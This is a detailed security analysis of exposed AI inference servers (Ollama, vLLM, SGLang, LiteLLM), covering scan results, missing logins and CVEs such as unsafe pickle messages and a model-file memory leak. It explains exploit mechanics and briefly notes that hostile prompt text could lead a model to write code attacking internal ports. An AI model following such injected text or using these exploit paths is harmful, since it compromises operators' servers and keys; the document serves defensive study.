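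Teams that share one GPU machine have a similar need, since loopback would restrict Ollama to that machine. An office network blocks access from the internet but still lets colleagues connect. *Remote Ollama access via Tailscale or WireGuard, no public ports* warns that "unintended users discover it and start building against it". By default, Ollama answers one request at a time for each model and queues up to 512 more, so one colleague's automated script can delay everyone else. A stranger's prompts would cause the same delays, and the owner might notice only that the machine had become slow.

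A third of the open servers LeakIX found were hosted by four companies: AWS (1,686), Hetzner (1,004), OVH (773) and Contabo (634). LeakIX concluded that these were cloud deployments and not hobbyists' home machines, but the conclusion may not hold for the other two-thirds. It also found servers with more than 30 models loaded, and some models that companies had adapted with their own data.

The AWS figure suggests that a better default would not solve the problem by itself. A new AWS security group blocks all incoming traffic, so on many of those machines somebody probably undid two safe defaults, one in Ollama or Docker and one in the cloud firewall. These operators wanted the server to be reachable. A third closed setting might have slowed them down, but only a login would have allowed them remote access while keeping strangers out. On Hetzner, where the firewall does nothing until the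 customer applies it, one change may have been enough to expose the server.

Sometimes another program changes the default, so the owner may never have touched OLLAMA_HOST. NVIDIA's agent software NemoClaw set Ollama to listen on all interfaces with no login, according to Digital Matters' *Local AI Agent Security* (2026). The Hacker News reports that the problem is in the setup that uses Ollama on a Windows host. The flaw, CVE-2026-65105, became public on 25 August 2026.

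### Official examples that forward every request

Ollama's FAQ has separate instructions for using a proxy or tunnel instead of changing the bind address. One example configures nginx, a common web server, to forward requests to Ollama. The other two use ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel, services that give a program on a private machine an address on the internet. The tunnel makes an outgoing connection, so it works behind a home router that would block direct incoming connections.

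None of the three examples adds a login, and Cornelißen points out that readers have to add one themselves. The nginx example also listens on port 80, the port for unencrypted web traffic, so someone who adds a password but not encryption will send the password in readable form.

These examples leave Ollama's loopback default unchanged, so checking its settings would not reveal the exposure. All three also change the server name in each request to "localhost", so even remote requests reach Ollama addressed to the local machine. A rule in Ollama that trusted local connections would therefore apply to everyone who used the tunnel.

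The example proxy configuration in Ollama's FAQ forwards requests without checking a password. A reader could reasonably assume that a proxy provides security, particularly since Ollama's maintainers recommend one to people who ask for a login. The maintainers could add a password check to the example with a few more lines of documentation. Readers would then have to create a password and use client programs that could send it, which has proved harder than expected.

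### The dispute over a built-in login

Users have been asking for a login since October 2023, according to LeakIX, which reconstructed the discussion from Ollama's public code repository. In September 2024 the project's founder, Jeffrey Morgan, turned down working code for a password check and recommended "a proxy in front of Ollama for the time being". By February 2025 several more contributions had stalled or been rejected. The local interface still requires no authentication, according to Ollama's current documentation, but the company requires a key for direct requests to its own hosted models.

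Morgan explained in December 2024 that people use many different login arrangements, so Ollama should concentrate on answering requests and let established proxies such as nginx and Caddy control access. Another maintainer wrote in January 2025 that Ollama is "an LLM inference engine" and that external projects add other functions. This argument has some merit, because a company may want to use its existing staff accounts, give each person a separate key and record who asked what. A single key built into Ollama would provide none of that, and the maintainers would have to look after security code that other projects already handle better.

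LeakIX replies that the people who expose Ollama to the network are mostly developers, researchers and hobbyists who follow a quick guide and won't learn to run a proxy. Exposing the server takes one setting, but securing it takes a second program, its configuration and usually an encryption certificate. LeakIX proposes a single key in Ollama's settings, which it estimates would need about 20 lines of code. It also criticizes Ollama for not warning users who set the server to listen on all interfaces.

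LeakIX's count of 12,269 open servers doesn't support its claim that nobody uses a proxy with a login. LeakIX counted only servers without a login, so the figure doesn't measure how many operators had added one.

Some operators did add authentication, then found that their other software could not use it. In *Add support for headers in the Ollama model node*, Loan_J described putting a remote Ollama server behind a password and trying to reach it from the workflow tool n8n, which had no field for the password. Putting the password in the server's address loaded the list of models, but the workflow failed when it ran. In GitHub's *Pass API key to Ollama requests*, a user of an assistant for the note-taking program Obsidian had a proxy that checked keys correctly. The assistant had a field for the key but apparently ignored it when the user selected Ollama.

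A team with a shared server on its network reported the same obstacle in JetBrains' *AI Chat Ollama API Key*. Support replied that ordinary Ollama has no key and that the team might need another proxy to translate between the two setups. A person renting a server from OVH had to write the missing token field for Open WebUI, and offered it to the project in GitHub's *Pass token auth per Ollama Base URL* (2024). Adobe's *Ollama embedding model configuration options* describes a form with no key field and tells administrators that security "depends on network access to the Ollama host".

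Client makers leave out support for a key because Ollama doesn't have one. In March 2026, a reviewer for the home-automation program Home Assistant wanted to close a proposal on GitHub for key support because "this isn't a feature offered by Ollama". Another participant objected that they needed it to reach their own server. Ollama's maintainers tell users to put the login in a proxy, so operators must choose between a protected server that some programs can't use and an open one that works with all of them.

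A built-in key would give client makers one official authentication scheme to support, which is a better argument for it than the small amount of code it would need. A proxy can enforce any scheme, so it could accept the same key. People with older clients could not turn the key on until those clients supported it.

### Rapid7's scan of November 2026

Rapid7's scan of model lists on 10 November 2026 is the best evidence of what happens to Ollama servers that stay open. It found signs of outsiders on 4,209 of 7,675 open servers (54.8%). Germany had the most open servers (1,306), followed by China (1,130) and the United States (1,097).

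A model list can reveal outsiders because Ollama lets anyone who can reach it download, copy or create models, and each one appears in the list under its name. The name of a downloaded model can include the address it came from. Cornelißen breaks the findings down by type of trace:

| Trace in the model list | Servers | Share of all 7,675 |
|---|---|---|
| Marker names, such as ones containing "beacon", some with the server's own address | 3,091 | 40% |
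| Models fetched from a bare numerical address | 1,817 | 24% |
| Models fetched through free tunnels or throwaway model stores | 1,721 | 22% |
| Models named after GPT-4o, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus | 1,190 | 16% |
| Coded paths to files | 55 | 0.7% |

One server can carry several of these types. The fetched models were probably a test, since a download from an address that a stranger controls shows the stranger that the server obeys commands and can make outgoing connections. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers tested Ray clusters in much the same way. Some markers from June were still there in November.

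The 55 servers with file paths are the most worrying. Besides password files, the paths pointed to Amazon cloud configuration and to environment variables, where operators often keep keys. On ten servers, they also pointed to the private key that identifies the machine to Ollama's service.

The famous model names are weaker evidence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has released those models for people to run themselves, so the entries are probably small models under false names. An outsider might rename a model to resell access to it, but an owner might also rename one to work with a program that accepts only OpenAI's model names, and a decoy server might list these names as bait. The marker names alone cover 40% of the open servers.

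Rapid7 also found that 79% of the servers listed at least one cloud model. These models run on Ollama's computers, and the local server only forwards requests to them. If the owner has signed in, a stranger who sends a prompt to the open server may use up the owner's paid allowance. The stranger needs neither a key nor a software flaw, because the server sends the request under the owner's identity.

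The 79% figure does not measure how often this happens, because Rapid7 sent no requests to the models and could not tell which servers had signed in. Outsiders can add models, so they may have added some of the cloud entries. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* reports that Rapid7 found no successful abuse of a subscription. Owners who use only local models can switch off the cloud functions, but this also disables Ollama's web search.

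According to Ransomfeed, Rapid7 only read information during the scan and did not establish whether any break-in or theft had succeeded, and it warned that exposure statistics should exclude likely decoys. It is also unclear from a name whether its author was a criminal, a researcher or a curious passer-by. The scan also misses anyone who only sent prompts, which is the simplest form of LLMjacking. Sysdig describes an attacker who used an open Ollama server this way to power an attack tool. The 54.8% is therefore the share of servers with suspicious entries, and the share that strangers have used could be higher or lower.

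One unexplained entry still means a lot of work for the server's owner. Rapid7 advises treating the server as compromised. Cornelißen's checklist includes disconnecting it, preserving the evidence, replacing every key it could read and rebuilding it from scratch. If the server handled personal data, European law may require the organisation to report the breach within 72 hours of learning of it.

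### Two flaws that exposure made serious

LeakIX argues that the missing login makes "every future Ollama CVE automatically unauthenticated", meaning that anyone who can reach an open server can try to exploit the flaw. Two flaws, from 2024 and 2026, support this argument.

The first, CVE-2024-37032 or "Probllama", was in the function that downloads models. A model arrives in pieces, each with an identifier supplied by the model registry. Ollama used this identifier to decide where to save the piece, without checking the identifier's format. A malicious registry could therefore send an identifier that made Ollama save a file outside the models folder. An attacker could use this to run their own code on the server.

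Containers made this worse because, according to LeakIX, Ollama normally runs with full administrator rights inside its container. An attacker therefore took over the container at once, and sometimes the host too if the operator had shared the host's folders with it. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.1.34, but in early 2026 roughly 1,000 of the 12,269 servers LeakIX found were still vulnerable. The coded file paths that Rapid7 saw on 55 servers resemble attempts to exploit this flaw, although Rapid7 doesn't know which versions those servers were running.

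An attacker could order an open server to download from a hostile store, but would have had to persuade the owner of a private server to do it.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-7482, was found by the security firm Cyera and leaks the server's memory. It is known as "Bleeding Llama". A file in GGUF, the format Ollama uses for models, records where each block of numbers begins and how large it is. As ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) explains, an attacker could submit a file that listed more data than it held. Ollama then read past the end of the file's data into neighbouring memory. The attacker could send the leaked memory to their own server with Ollama's normal function for publishing models.

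That memory could contain prompts, keys, environment variables and parts of other users' conversations. The attack took three requests and required no login. ThaiCERT repeats Cyera's estimate of more than 300,000 exposed servers. That estimate is many times larger than the counts of open servers from LeakIX and Rapid7, and it does not show how many were running a vulnerable version.

According to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026), Ollama released the corrected version, 0.17.1, on 25 February 2026, more than two months before Cyera disclosed the flaw on 5 May. Echo, an outside organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers, assigned one to the flaw. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, published its notice on 7 May.

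For almost ten weeks, operators could install the fix but had no public warning of why it was urgent. Vulnerability scanners had no published entry to match, and version 0.17.0 looked to administrators like any program one update behind.

Holding back the details is normal practice because it gives people time to update before attackers learn of the flaw, but it works only if they do update. Ollama downloads updates automatically on macOS and Windows, but on Linux the operator has to run the installer again, and a container needs a new image. Most rented servers run Linux, so the machines most likely to be exposed were the least likely to get the fix automatically. Malware Patrol's *Over 14000 Ollama instances exposed to the internet* reports that only about 7% of an earlier sample of 4,400 exposed servers had the latest stable release. Ollama's code is public, so attackers could look for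 the flaw by comparing the two versions.

NewMaxx then told Windows users to install the corrected version but turn off automatic updates because the Windows updater had two unfixed flaws.

A login would have prevented strangers from trying to exploit the flaws on every server they could find, and given slow-updating operators some protection until they updated. It would not have removed either flaw, nor would it protect an owner who downloads a model from a hostile store.

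### What Ollama has and what it lacks

Of the five measures of default isolation, Ollama has only loopback binding, and its container instructions bypass that. It does not require a login, whichever address it listens on, and it accepts both prompts and commands to change models at the same address. It does not encrypt its own traffic, though this matters less than with Ray because Ollama normally runs each model on one machine.

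Ollama also doesn't limit which addresses it fetches models from or sends them to. Restricting outbound connections would be easier here than on a Ray cluster, where jobs may need almost anything on the internet, because most Ollama owners get their models from one or two registries. Cornelißen recommends allowing connections only to those registries. This would have blocked downloads from bare IP addresses and throwaway registries, making both flaws harder to exploit. Strangers could still have sent prompts, used a signed-in cloud account and deleted models.

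Most of these outcomes would have been different if Ollama had built-in support for an access key and refused to listen beyond loopback until the operator set one. An optional key would do little for people who copy one line from a guide and stop once the connection works. If the key were required, that line would produce an error explaining that it was missing. NemoClaw's developers would have had to create a key before their software could expose Ollama beyond loopback. The official container would also need a key, because Ollama listens on all interfaces inside it, but the container could generate one when it first starts.

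The refusal would not cover a proxy or tunnel on the same machine. Requiring the key for local connections would cover them, but it would break the simple private use that most people install Ollama for. It makes more sense to keep loopback access without a key and add a login to the three examples in the FAQ.

Even the narrower change would disrupt many working installations. After an update, a phone or chat page that connects to the model would stop working until its owner set a key, and a program with no field for the key would need an update too. Operators who already have an authenticating proxy on another machine would want a way to turn the check off. Guides would probably include that setting, as they now include 0.0.0.0, so some servers would remain open. But turning off a login is harder to do by accident than changing an address.

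## vLLM and other engines: inference spread over several machines

Ollama can default to loopback because it normally runs each model on one machine. vLLM and SGLang, another open-source engine for data centres, can split a single model across several machines, which must exchange data for every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) the model writes. Binding to loopback would cut these machines off from one another. Both engines let the machines connect without a login or encryption, and leave operators responsible for keeping outsiders off the network.

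They had a reason, since encrypting most of this traffic can slow a model badly. But most of the serious flaws were in the control messages, a small part of the traffic that can be protected with little slowdown.

### Why the machines talk constantly

Some models do not fit on one machine. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter, while a server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory. Teams also split smaller models for speed. A GPU must read the weights from memory for each new token, and several GPUs can each read a share at the same time. According to *SiFAR* (2026), this can shorten the wait for each token even when the model fits on one GPU.

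The usual method is tensor parallelism. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by large tables of numbers. Each GPU holds a slice of every table and computes part of the layer's result. The GPUs then exchange their partial results and add them up, an operation called an all-reduce. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) places two all-reduces in every layer, one after the attention step, which relates a token to earlier ones, and one after the calculations that follow it. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 160 all-reduces for each token it generates.

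No GPU can continue until it has the total. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) reports measurements from a machine with NVIDIA H200 GPUs, with the model split eight ways. The all-reduces took up to 49% of the time spent reading prompts and 19% of the time spent writing answers. As far as the researchers know, neither vLLM nor SGLang fills that time with other computation by default.

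Those GPUs were also close together. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives 450 GB a second for links inside a DGX H100, NVIDIA's eight-GPU server, but only 50 GB a second per GPU between such servers. Any further slowdown in the network also slows the model.

### What the API key covers

A vLLM installation has several channels, and most of them accept anyone who can connect:

| Channel | What it carries | Login | Encryption |
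|---|---|---|---|
| Collective operations | Partial results that GPUs exchange and add up | None | None |
| Start-up store | Details the machines need to find one another | None | None |
| Control messages | Instructions that coordinate the machines | None | None |
| Attention-state transfer | A model's stored work on a prompt, so that another machine can continue from it | None | None |
| gRPC service, off by default | Prompts, and commands to pause or stop the engine | None | None |
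| Web interface, ordinary requests | Prompts and answers | Optional key | Optional TLS |
| Web interface, health checks and load figures | Whether the server works and how busy it is | None, even with a key | Optional TLS |

vLLM's security documentation describes all communication between machines as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. Much of this communication relies on features of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. PyTorch's developers intended these features only for internal use and left out authorization for performance reasons.

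vLLM may use PyTorch's start-up store even when it runs on a single machine, and by default the store listens on all interfaces. If the machine has a public address and no firewall, a stranger could connect to the store even if the operator had secured the web interface.

The operator can set an API key for vLLM's web interface, but the key protects only URL paths that begin with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere, which most client programs use. A stranger can still run the same model without a key through a path that vLLM provides for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service. Other unprotected paths let a caller pause the model, cancel other people's requests or replace the model's weights. A scan that tried only the commonly used paths would count such a server as protected.

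The maintainers have extended the key's coverage. According to an earlier edition of the documentation, the key applied only to addresses under /v1 and left open a text-generation address that it now covers. But that edition's list of open addresses did not include the command to replace weights. There is a practical case for leaving health checks open, because load balancers use them to detect which servers are working. Leaving the weight-replacement command open is harder to justify, because the training program that sends the weights could also send a key.

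vLLM's maintainers advise operators not to rely on the key alone. They recommend an authenticating proxy that passes on only a list of chosen addresses and blocks the rest. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, the guidance for another model server, also leaves encryption and user logins to a proxy. This works for people who send prompts, but a proxy in front of the web interface does nothing for the connections between machines.

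### How much data two machines exchange

Suppose a model has 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, which means that it represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, each list takes up 16,384 bytes. Two all-reduces in each layer give:

8,192 × 2 bytes × 2 all-reduces × 80 layers = 2,621,440 bytes, or about 2.62 MB per token

Network traffic depends on how many participants share the work. In the common ring method that *KernelSight-LM* models, each of P participants sends 2(P − 1)/P times the size of the data. With two machines the factor is 1, so each machine sends and receives 2.62 MB per token. With four machines the factor is 1.5, so each sends 3.93 MB. These figures count each machine as one participant and assume that its GPUs have already combined their results over the faster links inside it.

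When the two machines together generate 1,280 tokens a second, enough to serve 64 people at 20 tokens a second, each machine sends about 27 Gbit/s. Reading prompts takes more bandwidth because the model can process many tokens at once. At 10,000 prompt tokens a second, each machine sends about 210 Gbit/s.

Two DGX H100 servers could carry either load, since each has eight network cards that together provide 3,200 Gbit/s. Two rented machines with 25 Gbit/s connections could not carry the smaller load, even without encryption.

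A model of this shape has roughly 70 billion parameters and fits in one eight-GPU server, so a team with such a server does not need to use the network. vLLM's maintainers did not expect tensor parallelism across several machines to be common, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026). The calculation applies to teams that have only smaller machines, want faster answers or run much larger models.

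### When encryption becomes the bottleneck

Encryption limits inference speed when it can't keep up with the traffic between machines. Published measurements vary widely with the hardware. Red Hat reached 6 Gbit/s on one processor core with IPsec, which encrypts traffic between two machines without changes to the programs that send it. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) reports about 3,600 MB/s, or 29 Gbit/s, for encrypting network data with AES, the standard cipher, on all 16 cores of an AMD EPYC 7302P server processor. The paper attributes part of the shortfall against its 100 Gbit/s network to the way the test triggered the processor.

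Some network cards can do the encryption themselves. BALBOA built it into a programmable card, which filled the 100 Gbit/s link. In the forum thread *CX6-DX Crypto enable card IPsec full offload performance*, a user of an ordinary card, NVIDIA's ConnectX-6 Dx, reported only 58 Gbit/s on a 100 Gbit/s port, whether the machine used 4 processors or 32. The user was asking how to reach 90 Gbit/s, so a better configuration may exist. NVIDIA advertises up to 800 Gbit/s for its newer cards.

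These speeds set the following upper limits for the example. A real system would be slower because the limits account only for network transfer time.

| Encryption | Speed | Most tokens per second | Shortest time to read an 8,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec on one processor core (Red Hat) | 6 Gbit/s | 290 | 28 seconds |
| AES on 16 cores (*RoCE BALBOA*) | 29 Gbit/s | 1,370 | 5.8 seconds |
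| IPsec on a ConnectX-6 Dx card (forum user) | 58 Gbit/s | 2,770 | 2.9 seconds |
| AES on a programmable card (*RoCE BALBOA*) | 100 Gbit/s | 4,770 | 1.7 seconds |
| NVIDIA's newer cards (vendor's figure) | 800 Gbit/s | 38,000 | 0.2 seconds |

WireGuard, a simpler encrypted tunnel, also runs on the processor. It reached about 17.5 Gbit/s in a published benchmark, which would not be enough to generate 1,280 tokens a second. The 16-core result would be just enough, but it would leave no processor time for scheduling requests or running the rest of the server. None of the software measurements comes near the 210 Gbit/s needed to process prompts.

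Software encryption has another drawback on fast clusters, which often use RDMA. With RDMA, a network card writes directly into another machine's memory and bypasses the operating system. WireGuard and software IPsec work inside the operating system, so they can't encrypt this traffic. An operator who wants to use them has to send the data by a slower route, and the encryption adds its own overhead.

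A card that encrypts RDMA traffic avoids this problem. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7* datasheet lists IPsec for RoCE, the form of RDMA that runs over Ethernet, and at Hot Chips (2025), a chip design conference, NVIDIA promised full-speed encryption on the later ConnectX-8. These are the manufacturer's claims, and the BALBOA researchers reported that the encryption hardware on NVIDIA's BlueField cards could not keep up with the full speed of their links. The choice of encryption method also depends on the card. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024) explains that PSP, a newer method for data centres, needs particular cards, while TLS is faster when the processor has to do the encryption. A team that rents machines may be unable to choose which cards they contain.

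The delay from encryption can matter even when there is little data. Sending one person 40 tokens a second from the example model generates less than 1 Gbit/s of traffic, but each token still waits for 160 all-reduces. If encryption added 20 microseconds to each all-reduce, a token would take 28.2 milliseconds instead of 25. The BALBOA card's encryption step takes 25 nanoseconds, which would add a few microseconds per token.

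Pipeline parallelism splits the model differently and can remove most of the traffic. One machine runs the first 40 layers and passes its result to a second machine, which runs the other 40. For each token, only one 16,384-byte list then crosses the network, instead of 160 such lists. At 10,000 tokens a second this is 1.3 Gbit/s, which Red Hat's single processor core could encrypt. However, each token still goes through the layers one after another, so the second machine does not make an individual answer faster, and both machines need several requests in progress to stay busy.

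A team that owns its machines can instead connect their GPUs through a switch that nothing else uses, which protects the partial results without slowing inference. A port that listens on all interfaces is still exposed, because it also accepts connections through the machine's office or internet interfaces.

Inside a machine, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the data they send one another over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the overhead grows with the share of time a workload spends on collective operations. Tensor parallelism would therefore have the most encryption overhead within a machine too.

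### ShadowMQ: messages that can run code

The engines' control messages are much smaller than the partial results, but they were much more dangerous. Several engines sent them as Python objects in pickle, a format that can run code when a program loads it, as can the format Ray uses between its machines. These engines passed the messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, without checking who had sent them.

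In 2024, Oligo Security found that anyone who could connect to the message port of Llama Stack, Meta's software for building on its Llama models, could take over the server by sending it an object. Oligo then found almost the same code in other engines and traced it to copying. The affected file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server included code from both. Oligo published its findings in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ, as The Hacker News reported in *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025).

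Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* lists how the projects responded:

| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format, in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Moved users to a new engine without the flaw |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Began checking messages against a shared key in May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format, in June 2025 |
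| SGLang | Incomplete fixes at the time of the report |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No fix at the time of the report |

vLLM's maintainers describe their own response less favourably than Oligo does. They decided not to repair the old engine, because it had been off by default since version 0.8.0 and the fix would have required extensive changes. People who still used it across several machines were told to secure their network. OSV lists versions from 0.5.2 up to, but not including, 0.10.0 as affected.

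Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports on the public internet. It searched for the greeting that every ZeroMQ program sends, so the count includes programs unrelated to AI. Oligo states that some of the ports clearly belonged to working inference servers. This shows that the isolated network was sometimes missing, but not how often.

In March 2026, CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described two more SGLang ports that loaded pickled messages from anyone. *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989*, by the contributor zwang86 (2026), proposed filtering out dangerous objects. The filter added 300 to 500 nanoseconds per message, and the messages were not part of the model's main computation, so performance was no reason to leave them unprotected.

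One maintainer, ShangmingCai, approved the change but thought that SGLang usually ran on a guarded private network and that the flaws were "not as severe as depicted in the CVE". Another reviewer, kpham-sgl, objected that attackers would always find a way around a list of forbidden functions, and suggested TensorRT-LLM's method, in which the server creates a key at start-up and gives it to each machine so that the machines can reject unsigned messages. zwang86 preferred msgpack, which carries only data, because keys would have to be distributed and replaced. The change kept the filter for one local script and left the network ports for later work.

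The reviewer was right about the filter. In July, OSV's *CVE-2026-15969* (2026) recorded a way around it in another part of SGLang that let attackers run commands without logging in. The same month, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another unauthenticated port, in an optional backup feature. CERT/CC had received no answer from the maintainers, and SGLang still used pickle by default for internal messages. SGLang 0.5.10, the main version that fixed the March flaws, had not removed the practice that caused them.

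### Ports that listened more widely than intended

An isolated network also depends on each program using the address the operator gave it, and several did not. vLLM has a setting for the private address over which machines transfer attention state. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025), vLLM used this address only for outgoing connections, while PyTorch's store kept listening on all interfaces. An operator could enter a private address, see the transfer work and have no sign that the port was also open on other interfaces.

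vLLM had two similar faults. Its connection to Mooncake, a system for moving attention state between machines, loaded pickled messages from a port that listened on all interfaces. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives this flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The other fault was in a port that broadcast internal data to the machines in a cluster. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) describes the data as useless to an attacker, but a stranger could connect many times, leave the messages unread and block the model. vLLM chose this port at random, which made it difficult to write a firewall rule for it.

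Version 0.8.5 fixed all three faults. vLLM (2025) added the isolated-network rule to its documentation on 28 April 2025, two days before the Mooncake flaw became public. The current settings for attention-state transfer and for coordinating several copies of a model default to loopback, so the operator must enter another address before a second machine can join. This adds little work for someone already configuring a cluster, and the default prevents accidental exposure on a single machine.

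SGLang also defaults to loopback, but every serving example in its official installation guide configures the server to listen on all interfaces, according to Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang*. These examples override the safe default, as Ollama's container command does. One of SGLang's message ports listened on all interfaces regardless of the operator's setting.

The same kind of mismatch had already affected TorchServe, a model server that Amazon and Meta maintained. According to its documentation, the port for loading models was reachable only from the same machine. In 2023, researchers at Oligo Security found that a default configuration exposed the port to other machines. A model package can contain code, so an attacker who could load a model could take over the server.

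Binding the control port correctly does not always protect a server. In August 2025 the security firm Wiz disclosed flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's model server, that an attacker could exploit through ordinary requests. An error message revealed the name of a private area of memory, and a normal Triton function then gave the caller access to it. Only a login or a barrier in front of the request interface would have kept strangers from trying this attack.

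### Is a private network enough?

A private network would have kept strangers on the internet from reaching any internal port described here, without reducing speed. vLLM's maintainers have consistently relied on this argument. When someone reported a pickle flaw in version 0.6.0, they replied that the flaw was dangerous only if a user exposed internal functions to a network, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-568* (2026).

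But a stranger may be able to reach the private network through vLLM itself. If a model accepts images, a user can send an image's URL for vLLM to fetch. Unless the operator has listed the permitted domains, the URL can point to an internal service, and the request will come from a machine that the network trusts. vLLM can also let a model run Python code in a container if the operator enables this. The container has network access by default, so hostile text in a prompt could lead the model to write code that attacks PyTorch's internal ports.

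Once an attacker controls one machine, the private network does little to protect the others. In vLLM's old engine, the secondary machines loaded whatever the primary machine sent them, so an attacker who controlled the primary could take over all of them. An attacker elsewhere on the local network could also take them over by impersonating the primary.

An attacker can also use stolen credentials to reach other systems. When vLLM uses Ray to start work on other machines, it copies the main process's environment variables to every worker, except for a few and any that the operator excludes. These variables often include Hugging Face access tokens and cloud storage keys. An operator who kept those keys on one well-protected machine may not realise that vLLM has copied them to the rest.

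Encryption would not stop this either, because a captured machine holds the keys. Signing messages, as TensorRT-LLM does, keeps out an attacker who has only reached the network, but one who controls a participating machine can read the signing key and send valid messages. A data-only format such as msgpack still helps in that case, because loading a message does not by itself run code on the other machines. An engine needs both signing and a data-only format, since a forged but well-formed command could still stop the model.

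Organisations that must follow FIPS, the US government's standard for cryptography, may have to encrypt data in transit with approved methods, and vLLM's maintainers acknowledge that a private network does not satisfy that requirement. They suggest using IPsec or running a proxy beside each program to encrypt and authenticate its connections. For a model split by tensor parallelism, the organisation must then buy suitable network cards or accept slower answers.

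For everyone else, partial results and control messages seem to warrant different defaults. Leaving partial results unencrypted on a separate network is reasonable because encrypting them can slow inference. That reason does not apply to control messages, for which SGLang's contributor measured a delay of less than a microsecond. An engine could sign those messages with a key it creates at start-up, carry them in a data-only format and listen only on an address the operator has specified. Operators would have to specify that address on each machine and, as with Ray's tokens, copy the key to all of them.

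## LiteLLM and n8n: servers that have to accept outside requests

LiteLLM is an AI gateway that passes prompts from many programs to many model companies. n8n is a workflow tool that runs a series of steps when another service sends it a message. If either listened only on loopback, most of the programs and services that use it could not reach it.

Outside callers need only some of each server's functions. They send prompts or messages, while administrators create keys, add tools and edit workflows. Several of the serious attacks of 2026 used administrative functions, which an operator can keep on a private address.

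### What an AI gateway does and what it holds

Suppose a company has 20 applications that use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Without a gateway, each application needs a key for every provider it uses and code for that provider's request format. A gateway lets all 20 send requests to one address in one format. It checks the caller's key, adds the company's key for the chosen provider, forwards the prompt and records the cost.

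LiteLLM issues virtual keys to callers. An administrator can give each team a key with its own budget, and cancel that key without changing the company's OpenAI account. A separate master key controls the gateway. LiteLLM works with more than 100 providers, according to *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a report for the security firm Wiz.

This arrangement puts the company's provider keys, virtual keys and database password in the same program that handles every prompt and answer. The machine it runs on may also have valuable permissions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the security company Darktrace found a hijacked machine called "LiteLLM-Proxy" mining cryptocurrency in June. It also had access to Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's hosted-model service. According to Security Buzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack*, Darktrace's advice included closing SSH to the public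 internet. This has to be done outside LiteLLM, which has no setting that controls the SSH port.

Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* reports that over a third of the cloud environments the firm monitors contain LiteLLM. The share running a LiteLLM gateway may be smaller, because programs can also use LiteLLM as a Python library without a gateway. The figure also doesn't measure how many gateways accept connections from the internet.

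### Which functions callers need

LiteLLM's functions divide fairly cleanly:

| Function | Interface | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers, embeddings, audio | Request | Applications |
| Using a tool through the gateway | Request | AI agents |
| Creating keys, users and teams | Control | Administrators |
| Budgets, spending reports, audit logs | Control | Administrators, finance staff |
| Adding a custom check on prompts, written in Python | Control; runs the submitted code | Administrators |
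| Adding a tool or testing the connection to it | Control; can start a program on the server | Administrators |

LiteLLM's *Control Plane for Multi-region Architecture (Enterprise)* describes a similar split for companies that run gateways in several regions. Regional servers answer prompts, and one central server handles administration. The guide labels the setting that turns off the management functions as a paid feature, but not the setting that hides the web dashboard. If an operator only hides the dashboard, the management functions still work.

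Tool use needs more care than the table indicates. Agents usually reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software, and a tool may search a database or change a company's code. Wiz found MCP servers without a login in hundreds of environments, and more than a third of these servers returned real data to anonymous callers. One returned a named person's retirement-account balance. The request interface therefore needs a login even when outsiders cannot reach the control interface.

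### A connection test that starts a program

Some MCP tools run as programs on the gateway's own machine. To add one, an administrator enters the command that starts it. LiteLLM can test the settings before saving them by starting the program and checking that it responds. The administrator can then correct a typing mistake before it causes a colleague's agent to fail.

The test ran whatever command the caller supplied. GitHub's *GHSA-V4P8-MG3P-G94G* (2026) explains that any valid key was enough to test a tool, although saving one required an administrator role. Anyone with a virtual key meant for sending prompts could take over the gateway. The flaw, CVE-2026-42271, affected versions from 1.74.2 until LiteLLM fixed it in 1.83.7.

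In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), stressed that attackers needed a valid key. On some installations, however, a second flaw, in the web framework Starlette, could let attackers past the login without one. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* notes that outside researchers linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks that combined the two flaws.

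LiteLLM's fix restricted the tool test to administrators and limited local tools to a list of approved launchers. After the upgrade, staff without an administrator's role could no longer test tools, and existing tools with unlisted launchers stopped working until someone approved them. The administrator check provides most of the protection, because the list includes Python and Docker, which can run almost anything. An attack on Wiz's decoy servers used Python, so the list alone would not have stopped it.

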